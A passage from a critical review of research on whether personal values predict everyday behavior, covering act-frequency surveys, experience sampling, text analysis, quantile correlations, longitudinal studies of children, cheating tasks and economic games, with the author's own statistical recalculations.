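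A message on a screen is much weaker than neighbors' disapproval, and people in tight countries may give it little attention because they already know the norms. But when Acierno and colleagues adjusted for how accurately participants had guessed the true figure, the results stayed the same. Their experiment is good evidence against the idea that people in tight countries are more ready to follow any norm they hear about, but it doesn't test what happens when breaking a norm has consequences.

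The country comparison is consistent with the failed tests of 2014, 2017 and 2019. Elster and Gelfand compared the same links between values and behavior in different countries, while the other researchers compared different values within one group of people. If a strict society puts about equal pressure on helping, worship and ambition, all the links will be weaker there, but the links for popular values won't be weaker than the rest. Social pressure could then explain some of the difference between countries but very little of the difference between benevolence and stimulation.

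Social pressure probably weakens the effect of values when breaking a norm has serious consequences. But the evidence comes mostly from self-reports, and the average popularity of a value does not reliably predict where this happens. To judge whether a colleague's values will affect a particular decision, it is more useful to consider what the colleague could lose by acting on them than how popular those values are.

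## Ordinary acts that were not chosen to fit a value

In most studies so far, researchers chose acts in advance that they expected to express mainly one value each. This is a sensible way to test a theory of values, but it leaves out most of what people do in an ordinary week. People spend far more time on things like washing the dishes or taking the bus, which few researchers would choose as expressions of a value, than on seeking thrills. Values could therefore predict the chosen acts fairly well and still predict little of everyday behavior.

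Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, even though Schwartz is a co-author. They add that the usual method tends to exclude acts that several values promote. In two studies, they therefore looked for signs of values in acts that nobody had selected with values in mind.

### A year of everyday acts

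The first study used a list of 209 acts that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had compiled to cover the main activities of daily life, from ironing to betting on sports. The researchers analyzed answers from 703 Poles. Psychology students had recruited them from among their relatives, friends and acquaintances. Participants reported how often they had done each act, on a scale from "never in my life" to "more than ten times in the past year". About two weeks later, they filled in the PVQ-RR, a questionnaire that measures nineteen values.

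Skimina and colleagues centered the value scores, adjusted for age and gender, and correlated every value with every act. Most of the almost 4,000 correlations were weak. Some of the strongest were for tradition, which correlated at 0.34 with praying and 0.37 with listening to religious programs. Valuing independent thought correlated at 0.32 with buying a book, and hedonism correlated at 0.26 with getting drunk.

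Even the correlation between valuing tradition and praying is modest, and it is partly circular because tradition scores on the PVQ-RR, like those on the SVS, include attachment to religious traditions.

The two benevolence values both correlated with giving to charity at −0.01. Benevolence concerns the people close to oneself, and charity mostly goes to strangers, so the lack of a correlation is not very surprising. But the part of universalism that concerns justice and protection for all people correlated with giving to charity at only 0.05 and with volunteering at 0.07. Skimina and colleagues suggest that this value showed no clear relation to behavior because the list had no acts relevant to its goal. This explanation is hard to accept, because giving to charity and volunteering both seem relevant.

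It works better for some of the other values. The list has few acts from work or school and none in which people cooperate or quarrel, so people had little chance to report the acts through which they usually pursue achievement or look after their friends. The study therefore can't show whether people who value benevolence treat their families better.

The answer scale is also too coarse to distinguish someone who prays every morning from someone who prays once a month. Most adults presumably choose the top answer for cooking or washing dishes, so the answers will vary little, which will weaken their correlations with values.

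Personality traits correlated somewhat more strongly with acts from much the same list. Skimina and colleagues cite work by Elleman and others, who took the ten acts most strongly related to each of the Big Five traits (five broad dimensions of personality). The average correlation ranged from 0.18 for emotional stability to 0.36 for extraversion, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for values. The samples differed, which may explain part of the gap, but the comparison gives an idea of how well a questionnaire can predict acts of this kind.

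### How much of this could be chance

Skimina and colleagues also added up the ten acts that correlated most strongly with each value, after reversing those that correlated negatively. The sums correlated with the values at between 0.25 and 0.45, with a mean of 0.32. These correlations are much higher than those for single acts, but the researchers picked the acts and tested the sums in the same 703 people, so any chance correlation that helped put an act on the list also inflated the sum's correlation.

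We can estimate how large the effect of luck would be. In a sample of this size, a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 0.04. If a value were unrelated to all 209 acts, its largest correlation would still be about 0.11 in one direction or the other, and its ten largest would average about 0.09. Adding the ten acts together then raises the figure further. If the acts vary about equally, the correlation with their sum is:

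r_sum = 10m / √(10 + 90c)

Here m is the average correlation between the ten acts and the value, and c is the average correlation among the acts. With m = 0.09, the sum of the acts correlates with the value at 0.28 if c = 0 and at 0.15 if c = 0.3. So a value with no real connection to any of the acts could still have a correlation in this range with their sum, which makes the mean of 0.32 much less impressive than it looks.

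The sum depends so much on how the acts relate to one another that it is easier to compare the average of the ten single correlations with the 0.09 expected from chance. The table shows this comparison for all nineteen values, with averages calculated from the published correlations, ignoring their signs.

| Value | Strongest link with an act | Average of the ten strongest | Sum of the ten acts |
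|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Listening to a religious program, 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Self-direction: thought | Buying a book, 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Hedonism | Getting drunk, 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Power: resources | Reading a sacred text, −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Stimulation | Getting drunk, 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Universalism: nature | Changing a habit to help the environment, 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
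| Achievement | Listening to a religious program, −0.21 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | Saying a blessing at a meal, 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Security: societal | Listening to a religious program, 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Security: personal | Reading poetry, −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Humility | Using an MP3 player, −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Conformity: rules | Getting drunk, −0.19 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
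| Power: dominance | Making a bed, −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Universalism: concern | Reading a sacred text, 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Benevolence: dependability | Having a hangover, −0.16 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Self-direction: action | Saying a blessing at a meal, −0.17 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Face | Reading a book about religion, −0.17 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Universalism: tolerance | Cleaning the house, 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
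| Benevolence: caring | Reading a fashion book, −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Tradition and independent thought score about three times the average expected by chance. Hedonism and power over resources score more than twice that average, and stimulation and concern for nature about twice. Most of the other values probably have a real relationship with behavior, but it is too weak to be of much use. The caring part of benevolence barely exceeds the chance level. Its sum is as high as 0.31 only because its ten acts are largely unrelated to one another, which makes chance effects add up faster.

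Skimina and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. They judged the patterns to be clear for four values (independent thought, stimulation, tradition and concern for nature), weak for six and absent for the other nine. Their judgment rested partly on whether the acts made sense as expressions of the value.

That kind of judgment is risky when made after seeing the results. Humble people used MP3 players less often, which the researchers interpret to mean that self-confident people use them more. People who valued caring for those close to them read fewer fashion books, which might reflect a dislike of self-preoccupation. These explanations may be right, but anyone who knows the theory could explain almost any ten of the 209 acts. A better check would be to pick the acts using half of the sample and test them on the other half.

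Some of the less expected results are more persuasive because several acts show the same pattern. People who valued power over others did less of almost every kind of housework, including ironing, cleaning and cooking, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.17. Any one of these correlations would mean little on its own. But people who do one kind of housework often do the others, so the six correlations are not independent evidence.

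### What people value while they act

Skimina and colleagues distinguish between a value trait, which is how important a value is to someone in general, and a value state, which is how important it is to them at one moment, during one act. A person may rate kindness highly in general and never think of it while running for a train. The SVS and PVQ measure value traits. In the researchers' model, which uses these terms from their 2018 work, a situation brings a value to mind, more strongly in people who consider it important in general, and its importance at that moment motivates the act. For example, a driver who cares a lot about safety should feel its importance more strongly on the road and drive more carefully. They propose the model for later research to test.

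To measure states, researchers asked 374 Poles, mostly women in their early twenties, to install a phone app. It sent seven prompts a day for a week, at random times between 9:30 a.m. and 9:30 p.m. At each prompt, participants wrote what they had been doing for the past fifteen minutes and marked whether they had chosen to do it. They then rated how important each of nine values had been to them during the activity. Because participants described their acts in their own words and almost immediately, their reports relied little on memory and weren't limited to a list of acts.

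The participants reported 13,873 acts and marked 4,254 (31%) as imposed by other people or by circumstances. Skimina and colleagues excluded these because they assumed that such acts don't reflect people's values. After removing unusable answers, they had 9,416 voluntary acts from 369 people. But the excluded acts matter for prediction, because if nearly a third of what people do in a day isn't up to them at the time, their values can't directly decide much of that third. At most, values may have influenced earlier choices, such as which job to take, that led to these obligations.

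For each value, the researchers then selected the acts during which people had rated it as unusually important, and sorted these acts into 88 categories. Many results were unsurprising. Enjoyment made up 49% of the strong links between values and watching television. Being better than others made up 43% of the strong links for schoolwork done alone, and avoiding danger 44% for traveling in a vehicle.

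Other results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Power over resources had the largest number of strong links with sleeping, because its question was about gaining some advantage for oneself, and participants apparently thought that sleep was good for them. Concern for people in general had the largest number with working. Its question was about helping a stranger, and the researchers suspect that people took this partly as doing what others expected of them. The researchers concede that neither question measured the value they had in mind.

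In this study, benevolence, or helping people one cares about, accounted for 36% of the strong links for cleaning and laundry and 27% of those for cooking, more than any other value. In the first study, the caring part of benevolence had correlated at only 0.08 with cleaning and 0.04 with cooking.

The two results are compatible because they address different questions. In the second study, the researchers started from an act and asked what mattered to people while they did it. Predicting behavior from a survey means starting from a person's general values and working out what that person will do. Nearly everyone who cooks for their family may think of their family while doing it, however much they value benevolence in general. Benevolence would then be important during the cooking of most family meals, but researchers still could not tell from a questionnaire who cooks more often.

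An act can also bring to mind a value that had no part in causing it. People who generally valued their personal safety went running less often (a correlation of −0.14). Yet safety accounted for 13% of the strong links for physical activity, slightly more than excitement, even though people who valued excitement ran more often. Safety probably came up because people start thinking about injury once they are exercising. Treating ratings made during exercise as causes would wrongly suggest that valuing safety makes people run.

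The ratings still show connections between values and acts that correlations across people can miss. Participants linked creative hobbies both to helping people they cared about and to being better than others, and an act that opposing values can both motivate may correlate with neither. But to show that value states help to predict behavior, researchers would have to measure them before people act and check whether they improve on the questionnaire's predictions.

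### Whether the questionnaire is to blame

Weak correlations might also mean that the questionnaires measure values badly. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Values in Words* that a fixed list of values can't capture what people care about. Many people would say, if asked about their values, that they want to work hard or be a good mother, and neither answer clearly fits any of the ten value types.

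They tested this on 767 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants spent at least six minutes writing about the values that guided their lives, and at least six more writing about everything they had done in the past week. They also completed the SVS. A computer program then grouped words that tended to occur together into 16 themes for values, such as faith, honesty and work, and 27 for behavior, such as chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

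The SVS scores were related to 6 of the 27 behavior themes, and the value themes to 14. Boyd and colleagues conclude that asking people what matters to them is more informative than the questionnaire. But they counted any link that explained at least 1% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1. The comparison also favored the value themes, because there were sixteen of them and only ten SVS scores, so they had more chances to reach that level.

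A more serious problem is that the value themes and the behavior themes come from the same person's writing. "Child" belongs to a value theme about family and a behavior theme about family care, and "friend" also appears in both kinds of theme. A mother of small children will mention them in both essays. This connects her values with her week, but having children could explain the connection, and another mother who values family just as much may happen to write about her job.

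The scores are also crude. Boyd and colleagues cite a participant whose essay scored 4.76% on the work theme, against an average of 1.10%, and they see this as a sign of a guiding principle that the SVS missed. But the essay is 84 words long, so the score represents four words. Judging by the theme's typical words, these are "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one of them in the phrase "hoping for the best". The two uses of "best" make up half the score and may have nothing to do with work.

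In a second project, they applied the value themes to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had completed the SVS. Again, the value themes were related to many more behavior themes than the SVS scores. This time the researchers removed the words that appeared in both sets of themes, but they still measured both values and behavior from the same updates. Someone who writes about God will probably also write about worship, so the correlation between the two shows mainly that people return to the same subjects. Also, many of the behavior themes, such as severe weather and celebrities, are things people talk about rather than do.

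Skimina and colleagues point out that the SVS correlations in this research all fit the definitions of the values, while many of the correlations based on free writing made little intuitive sense. They think free writing is promising but that researchers may need a theory of values to interpret it. In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) combine the two approaches with a tool that searches text for references to Schwartz's values. They describe such methods as still at an early stage.

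Other value questionnaires don't seem to do better. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio set out to compare seven measures of values in 271 psychology students at Cardiff University (*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, 2018). They had to drop four, mostly because answers to questions that should have measured the same thing barely agreed. That left the PVQ-RR, the Basic Value Survey (a shorter questionnaire with six groups of values) and a task in which people repeatedly divide points between themselves and a stranger.

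The table shows how much of the variance in each outcome the three measures explained among the 236 students with complete data. Hanel and colleagues adjusted the percentages for the number of predictors. All three outcomes were self-reported, and mental health is not a behavior.

| Measure | Helping others | Environmental behavior | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Basic Value Survey | 6% | 8% | 3% (not significant) |
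| Dividing points | Under 1% | 2% | Under 1% |

The PVQ-RR was the best predictor every time. The result for dividing points is surprising because that task measures generosity through actual choices. Students who mostly chose equal splits reported helping others about as often as the rest did, with averages of 2.70 and 2.68 on a five-point scale. Value questionnaires predict everyday helping poorly, and replacing them with this task doesn't solve the problem.

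Hanel and colleagues mention another reason for the PVQ-RR's lead, which is that some of its portraits come close to describing behavior. One portrait, for example, describes a person to whom it is important to care for nature. Respondents who say they resemble this person are already telling us something about how they act, so the questionnaire may predict their environmental behavior partly because it already measures some of that behavior.

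That value, concern for nature, closely matches environmental behavior and correlated with it at 0.48. It explained 23% of the variance (0.48 squared), as much as all nineteen values together after the adjustment, so the other eighteen added practically nothing.

Much of the gap between the Cardiff correlation of 0.48 and the weak Polish results comes from counting several acts together. The Cardiff score combined twelve acts, such as turning off unused lights and walking short distances. Its alpha of 0.69 implies that the acts correlated with one another at about 0.16 on average. A value that correlated with each act at only about 0.23 would therefore correlate with the combined score at 0.48. In Poland, the same value correlated at 0.25 with changing a habit for the sake of the environment and at 0.21 with composting, though only at 0.10 with picking up litter.

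The researchers chose the twelve acts beforehand, so this score's strength, unlike that of the Polish sums, doesn't come from picking the acts that turned out to fit the value best. However, students reported their own behavior, in the same survey as their values. With that reservation, a person's concern for nature predicts fairly well how many such habits they have, though it is a poor predictor of whether they compost.

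## Strongly held values and behavior one or two years later

Each correlation so far describes a whole sample with one number. Lee and colleagues argue that this number is misleading because it averages a strong link among people who hold a value strongly with a weak link among everyone else. *Who is comfortable with their head in an oven* (Lee, 2023) illustrates the problem with the econometrician Roger Koenker's joke that, on average, a man should feel fine if you heat his head and freeze his feet.

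The idea is plausible because a goal that matters a lot to someone should affect what they do in many situations, while circumstances can easily override a goal that matters little. Lee and colleagues tested it by comparing values with self-reported everyday behavior in a large, varied sample. The link between a value and behavior was stronger when people considered the value more important. This held both for acts the researchers had chosen as expressions of particular values and for behavior that circumstances constrain, such as the share of spending that goes on clothing and footwear. The spending result is more surprising because some of that spending is unavoidable whatever a person's values, as when a parent has to buy shoes for growing children.

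### What a quantile correlation measures

Lee and colleagues used quantile correlations, which build on quantile regression. Ordinary regression draws a line through the average behavior of people at each level of a value. Quantile regression can draw the line through any percentile instead. At each level of the value, about nine in ten people fall below the 90th-percentile line, and about one in ten fall below the 10th-percentile line. To find the 90th-percentile line, a computer gives people above it nine times as much weight as people the same distance below it. Everyone in the sample affects every line, so researchers don't have to split people into groups.

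The slope of such a line depends on the units of the two measures. To remove the units, researchers run the regression in both directions and take the geometric mean of the two slopes:

r = √(slope of behavior on value × slope of value on behavior)

For example, suppose people rate the importance of tradition and report how many religious services they attend each month. The table shows invented slopes.

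| Percentile | Extra services per point of importance | Extra points of importance per service | Quantile correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50th | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 90th | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

At the 90th percentile, the first slope describes people who attend more services than nine in ten others who value tradition as much as they do, and the second describes people who value tradition more than nine in ten others who attend as often as they do. The 0.60 is therefore not the correlation among the tenth of people who value tradition most.

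A quantile correlation also measures how steeply one score rises with the other, and is a poor measure of how close people's scores are to the fitted line. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the values of 2,875 Australians in 2017 and 2019. One of the universalism values had a quantile correlation of 1.00 at the 60th percentile, although its ordinary correlation was no higher than 0.75. An ordinary correlation of 1.00 would mean that nobody's relative position had changed. Squaring a quantile correlation therefore doesn't give the share of variance explained, and a high quantile correlation doesn't guarantee good predictions for individuals.

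### Behavior after one and two years

In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Australian adults, measuring their values first and their behavior one and two years later. The sample ranged from 2,333 to 3,135 people, depending on the analysis. Highly important values correlated significantly more strongly with later behavior than less important ones did.

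The quantile correlation between valuing tradition and acts that express it hardly changed between the first year and the second. At the 90th percentile, it was 0.63 after one year and 0.66 after two, and at the 10th percentile, it was 0.22 and 0.20.

Tradition is a favorable case, since it was one of the two best predictors in the 2003 ranking and its questionnaire items partly measure religiosity. The lack of fading is also not very surprising, because people's values and habits both tend to be stable. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, for instance, scores on the four broad groups of values correlated at between 0.71 and 0.78 across two surveys. Someone who values tradition and goes to church this year will probably do both in two years' time, so this year's values should predict behavior in either year about equally well.

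The people who stayed in the Australian project may also have had steadier lives than those who left. Of the 7,453 people who completed the first values survey, only 45% completed the second. Those still taking part after two years were older and had put more weight on security, following rules and benevolence, and less on excitement, pleasure and achievement. The links between values and behavior might fade faster among young people who move house and change jobs.

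Lake and colleagues also found this pattern for charitable donations, which correlated with tradition and universalism. In her keynote, Lee calls the differences in donations between people high and low on a value small but significant. This fits the Polish study of everyday acts, in which concern for people in general was almost unrelated to giving to charity, because a modest link among the most committed people could easily disappear in an average across all participants.

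The gap of a year or more removes some problems with self-reports. A passing mood can't affect both sets of answers, and few people will remember their earlier ratings well enough to match them. But the gap doesn't remove bias that comes from a lasting self-image. A woman who thinks of herself as devout will probably still do so two years later, and may overstate how often she prays in the same way each time.

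### How the scoring could produce the pattern

A strong link at the top of a scale may also come from how researchers score the answers. In the Australian project, people saw 21 sets of five values and picked the most and least important in each. Unlike people who rate values one by one, they couldn't call everything important.

A value's score was then based on the ratio of "most important" to "least important" choices. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, and a value scored 1 if someone chose it equally often as most and least important. The scale is therefore four times as wide above this neutral point as below it.

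This stretching can make a link look steeper among the highest second scores. Suppose people score 0.5, 1 or 2 in a first survey, and by the second survey a third of each group have halved their scores, a third have kept them and a third have doubled them. The lowest second scores in the three groups are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which gives a slope of 0.5. The highest are 1, 2 and 4, which gives a slope of 2. The upper line is four times as steep, even though people with high first scores were proportionally no more consistent than people with low ones.

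The table compares some of the observed two-year stability figures with a calculation that assumes no real difference between levels. The calculation also assumes that the logarithms of the scores, which undo the stretching, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 and correlate at 0.6 throughout.

| Value | 20th percentile | 50th percentile | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power: resources | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
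| Tradition | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Achievement | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Stimulation | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Self-direction: thought | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Security: societal | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Benevolence: caring | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Average of all twenty values | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Calculation with no real difference | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The calculation comes close to the averages, so the scoring could account for most of the apparent stability of strongly held values. The standard deviation of 0.6 is a guess, but a reasonable one for a scale whose logarithms run from about −1.4 to 1.4.

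The same Australians completed a personality questionnaire with an evenly spaced five-point scale. Their traits were about equally stable at every level, with an average correlation of 0.75 overall and 0.74 at the 80th percentile. Lake and colleagues conclude that values and traits differ in nature. But if the scoring of values had caused the pattern, it would also be absent on an evenly spaced scale.

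The scoring should have less effect on correlations with behavior because it stretches only the value scores. If the logarithm of a value score correlated with behavior at 0.4 throughout, the quantile correlation would be roughly 0.23 at the 10th percentile and 0.47 at the 90th. The actual figures for tradition after one year were 0.22 and 0.63. On these assumptions, the scoring explains much, but not all, of the difference. It could explain more if most people rarely perform traditional acts and a few perform them very often, because the behavior scores would then be stretched too.

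Lake and colleagues consider whether measurement error could explain their results. They expect the most error in the middle of the scale, where people have expressed no clear preference. Since stability rises steadily instead of dipping there, they think error is an unlikely cause. Their argument is a fair answer on measurement error, but it doesn't address the uneven width of the scale.

Better evidence comes from a comparison with ordinary rating scales, which some of the same people had also completed. Neighboring values were more closely related at high levels of importance on both kinds of questionnaire. This suggests that the scoring doesn't fully explain the results, although the comparison concerns links among values, not links with behavior. Repeating the analyses of behavior with the logarithms of the scores would be a simple way to find out how much of the pattern remains.

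### Popular values and strongly held values

Strongly held values can predict behavior best even if widely endorsed values predict it worst, as the 2003 study found. The 2003 ranking compares different values, such as benevolence and stimulation, whereas Lee and colleagues compare people who differ on the same value. Most people care little about excitement, for example, but the few who care a lot about it may still act on it often.

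"Strongly held" here also means strong relative to other people. Someone who values power more than 90% of people do may still consider it less important than kindness, because hardly anyone puts power first.

The two findings overlap for benevolence and security, the most important values in the Australian sample. Neither value's link with behavior clearly strengthened as the value became more important. Lee and colleagues suggest that people act benevolently because of norms, whatever they value, and Lake and colleagues think the same may apply to security. Range restriction is another possible reason, since scores on popular values may bunch near the maximum.

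Whatever the reason, an exceptionally high rating for benevolence is no special help in choosing a babysitter after all.

### Whether behavior also changes values

In the University of Western Australia's *Values influence where we spend our time and money* (2019), Lee says that values directly influence everyday choices. Surveys like hers can't establish this, even when they measure behavior two years after values, because people may have already behaved that way when their values were measured. A better test is whether values predict later changes in behavior, and whether behavior predicts later changes in values.

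Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, followed 1,342 Swiss schoolchildren in 96 classes, with an average age of almost seven. The children reported their values up to four times, three to four months apart, by sorting twenty pictures of a character doing different things into an order from "very important" to "not at all important". Each time, their class teacher rated how supportive, disciplined, achievement-oriented and eager to learn they were, so the children's self-image couldn't directly affect both measures.

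The researchers estimated how each child's behavior developed over time and tested whether earlier values improved the prediction of later behavior. They then did the same for values, with earlier behavior as the predictor. The coefficients show how many points higher the later score was for each extra point on the earlier one.

| Values and matching behavior | From values to later behavior | From behavior to later values |
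|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement and achievement | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Self-transcendence and support | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Openness to change and learning | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Conservation and discipline | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 |

These effects are small. Children who valued achievement and power one standard deviation more than their classmates later scored about 0.05 points higher on achievement-oriented behavior, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect for discipline was less certain but at least as large as some of the others, so it gives little reason to think that conservation values work differently.

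In three of the four pairs, behavior predicted later values at least as well as values predicted later behavior. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues explain this with self-perception theory, the idea that people learn what they value partly by observing their own behavior. A boy who often helps his classmates may come to believe that he values helping. Teachers and other children may strengthen the effect by telling him he is kind.

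The evidence that behavior changes values is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared each child with the class average and not with the child's own average. A girl who is always more competitive than her classmates will tend to score high on both achievement values and achievement-oriented behavior in every survey. Her behavior in March can then predict her values in summer without having changed them. To tell whether behavior changes values, researchers would have to test whether she values success more than usual after a period in which she has been more competitive than usual.

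Values and behavior also moved in opposite directions in the group as a whole. The children's average centered score for self-enhancement, the value placed on success and power, fell from −0.38 to −0.79 over the four surveys, while their teachers' ratings of achievement-oriented behavior rose slightly, from −0.13 to −0.04. The ratings may have risen because schoolwork demanded more of the children, or because teachers paid more attention to achievement as the children grew older.

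Other researchers have also found that values and behavior influence each other in older children, with values predicting behavior more strongly than the reverse. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues cite Italian research in which aggressive adolescents later attached less importance to self-transcendence and conservation. If their behavior caused this, part of the link between adults' values and habits may exist because years of acting a certain way taught them to value it.

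## Cheating tasks, money games and pooled studies of helping and harming

Almost all the evidence so far relies on people remembering and describing behavior. Researchers can also record behavior directly, for example by giving people a chance to cheat or having them play a game for money. This avoids the distortions of self-reports, but the tasks are short and artificial.

### From opinions about cheating to actual cheating

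Feldman, Chao and colleagues (2015), in *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, examined how values relate to dishonesty in 107,087 people. They expected more dishonesty from people who value self-enhancement (power and achievement), and less from people who value self-transcendence or conservation. But 105,928 of the participants only said what they thought of dishonest acts or how likely they were to commit them. Another 1,024 let the researchers analyze their Facebook posts, and just 135 had an opportunity to cheat.

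The researchers pooled the opinions from twelve samples in a meta-analysis, but two international surveys supplied 97% of the respondents. One asked how wrong it is to make false insurance claims, buy stolen goods or commit traffic offenses. The other asked whether it is ever justifiable to claim benefits you aren't entitled to, dodge fares, cheat on taxes or take bribes.

For the cheating task, the researchers hired 135 Indian workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for ten US cents each. The workers completed a short version of the PVQ, then read that the European Union was funding the survey, that residents of EU countries would therefore receive a two-cent bonus, and that nobody could determine where they lived. In fact, the survey software recorded their locations, and none of them were in the EU, so anyone who claimed the bonus was lying for money. The researchers kept the bonus small because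 earlier work suggests that most people cheat only a little, and mainly when they can tell themselves they deserve the money.

For the Facebook measure, a program counted words in the status updates of users who had completed the SVS. Earlier research had found that liars use fewer pronouns and fewer words such as "but" and "without", but more verbs of motion and more words for negative emotions. The researchers combined these counts into an index of likely dishonesty.

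The table shows how each higher-order value correlated with dishonesty. Only the correlations in the first column, which are for opinions, are corrected for measurement error.

| Higher-order value | Opinions, corrected | Opinions | Cheating task | Facebook index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) | −0.07 |
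| Openness to change | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.08 |
| Conservation | −0.26 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.09 |

Feldman and colleagues say that values were more weakly related to cheating than to opinions, but they compare uncorrected correlations for cheating with corrected ones for opinions. When both sets are uncorrected, self-enhancement and conservation were about as closely related to cheating as to opinions. Only the Facebook correlations are clearly smaller for all the values.

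Shared method variance can inflate the correlation between values and opinions, but not the correlation between values and a lie that the researchers recorded. If shared method variance were the main source of the correlations, the correlation should have been much weaker in the cheating task. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.20 runs from about 0.03 to 0.36, so a substantial drop is still possible.

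About 17 of the 135 workers cheated. If the inclination to cheat is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.20 means that roughly 18% of the workers in the upper half on self-enhancement cheated, compared with 7% in the lower half. The relative difference is large, but it is only about twelve cheaters against five, and it could have disappeared if a few workers had decided differently. Having so few cheaters also limits how high the correlation can be. With 17, even a value that perfectly determined people's inclination to cheat would correlate with cheating at only about 0.62.

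The correlations for self-transcendence and openness to change each changed sign between opinions and the cheating task. Neither correlation in the task was significantly different from zero, but both differed from the corresponding correlation for opinions by more than chance would easily explain. Feldman and colleagues suggest that self-transcendence discourages people from harming others, and that the lie about living in the EU had no identifiable victim. But dodging fares and cheating on taxes have no identifiable victim either, and people higher in self-transcendence still tended to disapprove more in surveys made up largely of such questions. Perhaps people who care about others object to small frauds in principle but don't think of lying for a two-cent bonus as fraud.

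Their explanation for openness is harder to believe. They suggest that people who enjoy challenges avoid cheating because it would spoil the challenge, but naming one's country of residence isn't a challenge.

The Facebook results are weak evidence about dishonesty. In earlier tests, the word index distinguished lies from true statements at best 67% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 between the index and lying. If values were related to the index only through lying, the observed correlation of 0.10 for self-enhancement would imply a correlation of about 0.25 with lying itself. But people can avoid the word "I" for reasons unrelated to deception. Gender correlated with the index at −0.17, more strongly than any value did, perhaps only because men and women write differently. People with different values may also write differently.

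### Games in which kindness costs money

Economic games are better suited to measuring kindness, because researchers set the cost of each choice. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a partner, who must accept the split. PsyPost's *Homo economicus vs homo sociologicus* (2014) points out that someone who helps in everyday life may be altruistic, but may also expect a favor in return or want to avoid punishment. An anonymous dictator has neither of those selfish reasons to share.

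Lönnqvist, Verkasalo and colleagues (2013), in *Personal Values and Pro-Social Behaviour in Strategic Interactions*, explain when values predict behavior by distinguishing value-expressive acts from value-ambivalent ones. A value-expressive act can express one value or several that share a motive, while a value-ambivalent act can be motivated by conflicting values. They tested the distinction on 1,289 people who had played games for real money in China, Finland, Germany, Israel and the West Bank, and then on 56 people who played a dictator game.

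The table describes the decisions and the results. The rules follow the overview in Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*. The third column applies when people play once with a stranger.

| Decision | What the player decides | What a selfish player would do | Did values predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | How much of a sum to give to a powerless partner | Give nothing | Yes |
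| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to send money that grows on its way to the partner, who faces the same choice | Send nothing | Yes |
| Trust game, returning money | How much to give back to a partner whose investment has grown | Return nothing | Yes |
| Trust game, sending money | How much to invest with a partner who may keep it all | Send money if the partner seems likely to return enough | No |
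| Ultimatum game, making an offer | How much to offer a partner who can refuse and leave both with nothing | Offer enough to avoid a refusal | No |
| Ultimatum game, answering an offer | Whether to accept | Accept any amount | No |

Universalism in particular predicted who would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and who would return money in the trust game. Generosity always costs money in these decisions, so a selfish player has no reason to be generous. Sending money in the trust game, by contrast, may be a kindness or an investment. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may come from a sense of fairness or from fear that the other player will refuse. A player who refuses a low offer may object to the unfairness or may not want to be pushed around.

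The analysis included every sample in which the researchers had measured both values and behavior in such games, and 39 of the 41 had never been published, so the positive results are unlikely to be a selection of chance findings. It is less clear whether the researchers would have classified all the decisions the same way before seeing the data. The dictator game is the better test in this respect because the researchers predicted its result, but its sample of 56 people is small.

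*Do Human Values Explain Economic Behavior?* reports an experiment with lotteries, choices between earlier and later payments, and several games. Values helped to explain what people did when their choices affected someone else, but not what they chose in the lotteries or when they chose to be paid. Apparently values matter mainly when other people are involved, even though one might expect people who value excitement to gamble more. However, the games included the ultimatum game, for which Lönnqvist and colleagues found no link with values in a separate study.

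### How opposing motives cancel out

A small example shows how values can influence an act without predicting it well. Suppose that benevolence makes people offer more in an ultimatum game because they want to be fair, and that power makes them offer more because they want to secure the deal. Each value raises offers by 0.3 standard deviations for every standard deviation of its own, and the two values correlate at −0.5. A person high in benevolence therefore tends to be low in power and to lack the other reason for a generous offer. The correlation between benevolence and offers is:

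r = 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.15
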